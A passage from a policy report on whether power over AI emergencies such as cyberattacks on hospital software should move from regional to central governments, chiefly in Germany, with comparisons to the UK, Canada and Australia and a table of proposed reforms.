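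Smaller British reviews have come closer to the invented scenario. The Scottish Government has held eight workshops on national emergencies since 2022, including one on a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They led to follow-up work on sharing information and making officials more aware of existing plans. The UK government has also assessed how well local resilience forums could handle cyber incidents and failures of telecommunications, gas and electricity. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that most British plans still deal with one crisis at a time. A forum could have good plans for a power cut and for a cyberattack, but none for both happening at once while shops can't take cards.

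When auditors examined Australia's national exercises, the exercises had focused mainly on natural disasters. The Commonwealth had tested its cyber procedures, but they did not fit the Medicare breach. Canadian electricity companies take part in GridEx, a North American exercise that simulates cyber and physical attacks on the power grid. This practice would help Alberta's engineers more than Manitoba's hospitals. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, explores how advanced AI could endanger national security, but a written scenario cannot test whether federal and provincial officials can reach each other.

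None of these government exercises both used an AI scenario and included subnational governments. The exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe did use AI scenarios, but they had 15 to 20 senior officials play a national cabinet. In the first round, criminals misused a fictional model that the government had backed. In the second, a rival model appeared with public weights and few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had held over the first developer. Participants found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. In a federation, much of the information for that assessment would have to come from the regions.

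Participants in a series of American exercises made similar requests. They wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before the crisis began, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In the invented scenario, a national plan would meet only part of the need, because the hospitals in Manitoba or Saxony would need to know what they had to do under it.

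Germany and the UK are already preparing for the scenario in which a hostile state is responsible. Germany's defence ministry told the Länder in August 2025 about a total-defence planning exercise for 2026, and the Berlin Senate agreed to take part. The UK plans a home defence exercise in 2027 that will involve everyone from local responders to ministers. Its organisers could make it a much better test of an AI emergency by leaving the attacker unidentified until the last day.

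## Should power over AI emergencies move to the centre?

Central governments hold most of the legal power over AI companies, and their cyber agencies have most of the expertise. The dispute is over whether they should also be able to command the regional governments that run hospitals and disaster services. The evidence supports a stronger central role in detecting an AI emergency and dealing with companies, but the support for central command of local services is much weaker. German politicians and lawyers have argued about this for more than twenty years, mostly with floods, terrorism and epidemics in mind, and have set out the options in unusual detail.

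### The case for central command

Supporters of central control argue mainly that it is faster. One minister can give an order within minutes, while Germany's 16 Land governments may need a day to agree on its wording. Specialists are also scarce, and only a central authority can send the one available team to Brandenburg instead of Saxony. A developer would deal with a single official who could speak for the whole country. A national order would also cover every hospital, so no region would keep running software that its neighbours had switched off.

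Germany's liberal FDP made part of this case in questions to the government, which appear with the answers in the Bundesregierung's *Bevölkerungsschutz in der Zeitenwende* (2025). Its MPs accepted that the federal system had worked in the great majority of small, local disasters. They thought it failed when officials did not distinguish a national disaster from a local one, as in the Ahr valley flood of July 2021, which killed more than 130 people. They wanted the BBK, the federal civil protection office, to become a "central office" like the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), with a right to instruct Land authorities. They overstated the BKA's role by claiming that it takes over the response to major police incidents.

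The Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion) had proposed a broader transfer of power in *Zukunft des Bevölkerungsschutzes* (2021). Both the federation and the Länder would be able to legislate on disaster protection. The federation would take charge if a disaster affected the whole country, or if it overwhelmed several Länder and they wanted a uniform approach or could not agree on one. The federal government would first have to ask the Bundestag and get the Bundesrat's consent. Those votes would protect the Länder from a hasty takeover, but an attack on hospital software could do most of its damage before the members assembled.

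### The case for regional authority

Defenders of regional authority reply that a minister in Berlin may know which software is failing but not which hospital ward in Dresden depends on it. A mistaken national order also affects the whole country at once. If national specialists misjudged a fault and told every hospital to disconnect, unaffected hospitals would have to cancel operations.

Regions with their own legal powers and disaster staff also provide a fallback. They could keep working if attackers got into the central government's networks first, or if the national crisis staff relied on the AI system that had failed. This risk is plausible, because the AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 reached US federal agencies.

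The remaining arguments are political. Residents may accept an unpopular closure more readily from a locally elected government than from a distant national one. If national leaders used an AI emergency as a pretext to silence their opponents, they would need the help of police forces they did not control.

The German Länder defended their powers at a Bundestag hearing on 12 April 2021. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement by the chair of the interior ministers' working group on disaster protection, Götz (2021) argued that the pandemic did not justify more central powers. Götz credited federalism with measures that suited local conditions, and thought it had very probably helped contact tracing too.

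Götz spoke for governments whose powers were at stake. He was writing the day before Merkel's cabinet approved the national emergency brake and three months before the Ahr valley flooded. He also conceded, in a point that matters for AI, that modern dangers no longer fit clearly into one field of law and that the separation of civil defence from disaster protection was therefore reaching its limits.

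### What a German central office would need

Otto Schily, the interior minister who founded the BBK in 2004, wanted a constitutional amendment that would let the federal government coordinate the response to national dangers, but the opposition blocked it. In 2021 a new coalition promised to develop the BBK into a central office while respecting the existing division of powers.

*Zum Ausbau der Kompetenzen des Bundesamtes für Bevölkerungsschutz und Katastrophenhilfe* (Hermes, 2022), a legal opinion by a Frankfurt law professor for the FDP's parliamentary group, argued that that promise was hard to keep. It concluded that the BBK could go beyond organising voluntary cooperation only if parliament amended the Basic Law. The Basic Law currently allows central offices for only four listed tasks, such as criminal policing.

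The Constitutional Court generally forbids the federation from helping to plan or decide matters that belong to the Länder, even if the Länder consent to such "mixed administration". The two levels of government may still inform, consult and advise each other, as long as this does not transfer power.

Hermes drafted an amendment that would add population protection to Articles 73 and 87. Federal law could then oblige the Länder to share information or provide support, and the central office could make decisions that bound them. The Länder would remain responsible for disasters. In an AI emergency, the office could probably demand hourly figures on failed hospital systems from all 16 Länder. Whether it could order a Land to switch those systems off is more doubtful, because the amendment covers cooperation and not disaster response. Lawyers also disagree about whether a central office may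 instruct Land authorities at all. Hermes thinks it may, although he earlier took the opposite view.

He also explained that the Basic Law divides dangers by their source because a federal power over anything that threatened the population would have no limits. This is a good reason for the rule, even though it is awkward to apply when nobody knows the source of an AI emergency.

The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, so Land governments would have to vote to give up some of their freedom. They have accepted something much weaker, a joint competence centre where five federal and five Land representatives work together. Its steering group decides by consensus, and the centre cannot give orders. In January 2025 the Bundesregierung judged that this model had worked well, but avoided saying whether it wanted a central office. The present government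 is not considering an amendment.

### Keeping the split but settling it in advance

Many of the people involved accept the present division of powers but want governments to decide beforehand who leads, who shares information and when another body takes over the lead. For example, the national cyber agency might lead while an attack is spreading, and the health ministry might take over once specialists have confirmed that hospital systems are clean.

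Götz favoured such arrangements. He wanted fixed procedures for the conferences of ministers and heads of government, a named contact point in each government, and rules on access to data, all agreed before a crisis. For extreme emergencies, he suggested that the Länder prepare a joint crisis staff they could call up.

Germany's national fire brigades' association, the Deutscher Feuerwehrverband, expresses similar wishes in its *Positionspapier zur Zukunft des Bevölkerungsschutzes im Kontext der Zivilen Verteidigung (in Deutschland)* (2026). It points out that hostile states deliberately keep sabotage and cyberattacks below the threshold of a state of defence. Such attacks do not clearly fall under disaster or police law either. The association wants local units to act first, but within uniform structures from the municipality to the federation, so that crews from different levels can work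 together.

A motion by the Greens, *Die Zeitenwende in der Zivilen Verteidigung umsetzen* (Eckert, von Notz and colleagues, 2026), would give the centre a larger role. It proposes one federal unit that can take decisions across ministries in a national crisis. It also proposes making civil defence and disaster protection a "joint task" of the federation and the Länder, which would probably require a constitutional amendment too, given the ban on mixed administration.

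German local authorities worry that others will settle the pact for civil protection without them, and the association of towns and municipalities wants a say in it (DStGB, 2026). The interior ministry's paper on the pact does give municipalities a central role in carrying it out, including in crises short of war (BMI, 2026).

Advance agreements can be hard to reach and to keep. In 1988 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a "joint-decision trap", in which central decisions need the consent of regional governments, each can hold out, and outdated arrangements survive. Agreeing before the emergency avoids a search for consensus while hospitals are failing, but the governments still have to agree once and then keep to what they agreed. Several Länder did not keep to the political version of the emergency brake in March 2021.

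*Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) found a similar gap between AI plans and practice. The report, written for the Forum of Federations, an international organisation that studies federal government, draws on a May 2026 workshop with 17 experts from nine countries, including Canada and Germany. In many federations, the central government writes an AI strategy and leaves regions to carry it out. Some regions lack the staff and money, while others disagree with the strategy and are free to ignore it. Germany has created a conference of federal and Land digital ministers to coordinate on AI, but its decisions are not binding.

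The workshop covered the everyday use and regulation of AI and had no participants from Australia or the UK. Its findings are therefore weak evidence about emergencies, when governments may cooperate more willingly. They do suggest that an agreement on who does what needs funding and trained staff.

### How fast does the harm spread?

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates argued that regions should provide a public service when its effects stay within their borders, and that the case for central government providing it grows as more of the effects cross them. Almost all the effects of a fault in shared software would cross regional borders, so his argument favours central control. The American research on stay-at-home orders also supports a central response.

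But the fastest failures leave no time for anyone to take command. CrowdStrike's faulty update had disabled millions of computers before the company withdrew it. Only an automatic safeguard, or a technician with standing permission to disconnect systems, could have acted soon enough. Central command would help most with harm that spreads over hours or days, as WannaCry did. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November built up over weeks, which is long enough for governments to consult each other if someone notices the pattern.

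So far, the evidence on speed mostly supports issuing warnings centrally and letting local staff act on them. An AI agent that kept changing its methods for several days would strengthen the case for central command, but no government has yet faced one on that scale.

### Can regions hold enough expertise?

Even some defenders of federalism doubt that every region can have its own specialists. The SPD parliamentary group praised the federal system for its 1.8 million volunteers and its local knowledge, but thought that copying the federal expert agencies in each region would be inefficient and hardly possible. Whittington and colleagues report large differences in AI capacity between regions of the same country. Goiás, for example, was the first Brazilian state to pass its own AI laws, while AI work in some other states has barely begun.

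Regions can pool their resources, as four German Länder did with the emergency team CERT Nord. Carrying out an instruction also takes less expertise than investigating a model. A hospital technician who knows where an AI system connects to patient records can isolate the system without understanding why it failed.

Central governments are short of staff too. On 1 June 2026, the German interior ministry had filled 54.5 of the 63.5 posts in its civil defence division and was borrowing 11 staff from other agencies, according to the federal government. The national crisis staff and situation centre that the governing parties had promised were still being planned in July. Moving power to Berlin would achieve little until the federal government had enough staff to use it.

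### How far can central governments be trusted?

Wide emergency powers are risky even in democracies. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of those countries were probably in political trouble before their leaders declared an emergency, so the figure does not prove that the declarations caused the erosion.

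It is reassuring that Canadian judges ruled against the government in the convoy cases, but the first ruling came almost two years after police had cleared the streets. In an AI emergency, a company or province could likewise win its case against an emergency order long after the order had served its purpose.

Regional governments can also misuse or overuse emergency powers, and they imposed most of the pandemic restrictions in Canada and Australia. The best protection may be several governments that can each refuse to cooperate, along with courts and parliaments that act quickly. These checks would make both abusive and sensible national orders harder to enforce.

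### Which reforms are worth the cost?

Most of the useful reforms do not require a new constitution or a change in who commands the hospitals. The ratings below are rough estimates for the four countries together.

| Reform | Likely cost | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name a lead for AI emergencies | Very low | Low; in Germany the lead could direct only the federal side |
| Give regional officials classified warnings | Moderate, for security checks and secure communications | Low to moderate |
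| Hold joint exercises on AI | Moderate, mostly staff time | Low if voluntary, higher if compulsory |
| Put expiry dates on emergency orders | Very low | Moderate where a law lacks them |
| Turn the BBK into a central office | Moderate | Very high; needs a constitutional amendment |

Naming a lead is the best place to start. Ottawa could add one to its federal response plan, Australia could do so through the proposed AI crisis plan, and the British prime minister could simply choose a department. Each government should state when the lead would change and whom each region should call. A published contact for companies might have sped up OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach. But naming a lead gives it no new legal powers, and a state could still refuse to follow its advice.

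Giving local officials access to classified warnings would be harder. Germany's federal government has given the states secret material on the country's military operations plan, but leaves it to them to involve the municipalities. Eckert and colleagues want municipal staff to undergo security checks and districts to be required to protect the documents they receive. Checking a few people in every district would take months, and sharing secrets with them would make leaks more likely. Governments could start with each region's health and cyber chiefs and send everyone else plain instructions that leave out the secret information, since a hospital can disconnect a system without knowing how an intelligence service learned of the danger.

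Joint exercises can be small. Germany already tests its civil alert plan four times a year, and three of those tests only check that the alarm reaches people. Other countries could copy this cheaply by phoning every region's duty officer at night with a fictional AI warning. The Greens want a compulsory national exercise day each year, and the SPD parliamentary group wanted to make the Länder take part in the national crisis exercises, LÜKEX, and act on the results. Several Länder sent no ministry to LÜKEX 26, which is some reason to make participation compulsory. However, that would require more federal power over disaster protection than the Basic Law now gives.

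Expiry dates have almost no drawbacks, and the main emergency laws in Canada, Australia and the UK already include them. Australia's 20-day limit on approvals under its infrastructure law would be a sensible model for other countries' urgent orders to AI companies. The limit makes ministers reconsider an order after engineers have learned more about the fault. If the British government lengthens the 30-day limit after its review of the Civil Contingencies Act, it could keep the requirement for Parliament to vote within the first week. Recovery can last for months, but restoring records from backups seldom requires emergency powers.

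A central office in Germany would be the hardest of these reforms to achieve, and the country could get much of the benefit without one. An ordinary federal law could require the BSI to warn all 16 Länder of a shared software failure within an hour. If Hermes is right, the federal government would have to rely on the Länder's agreement to get reports from them.
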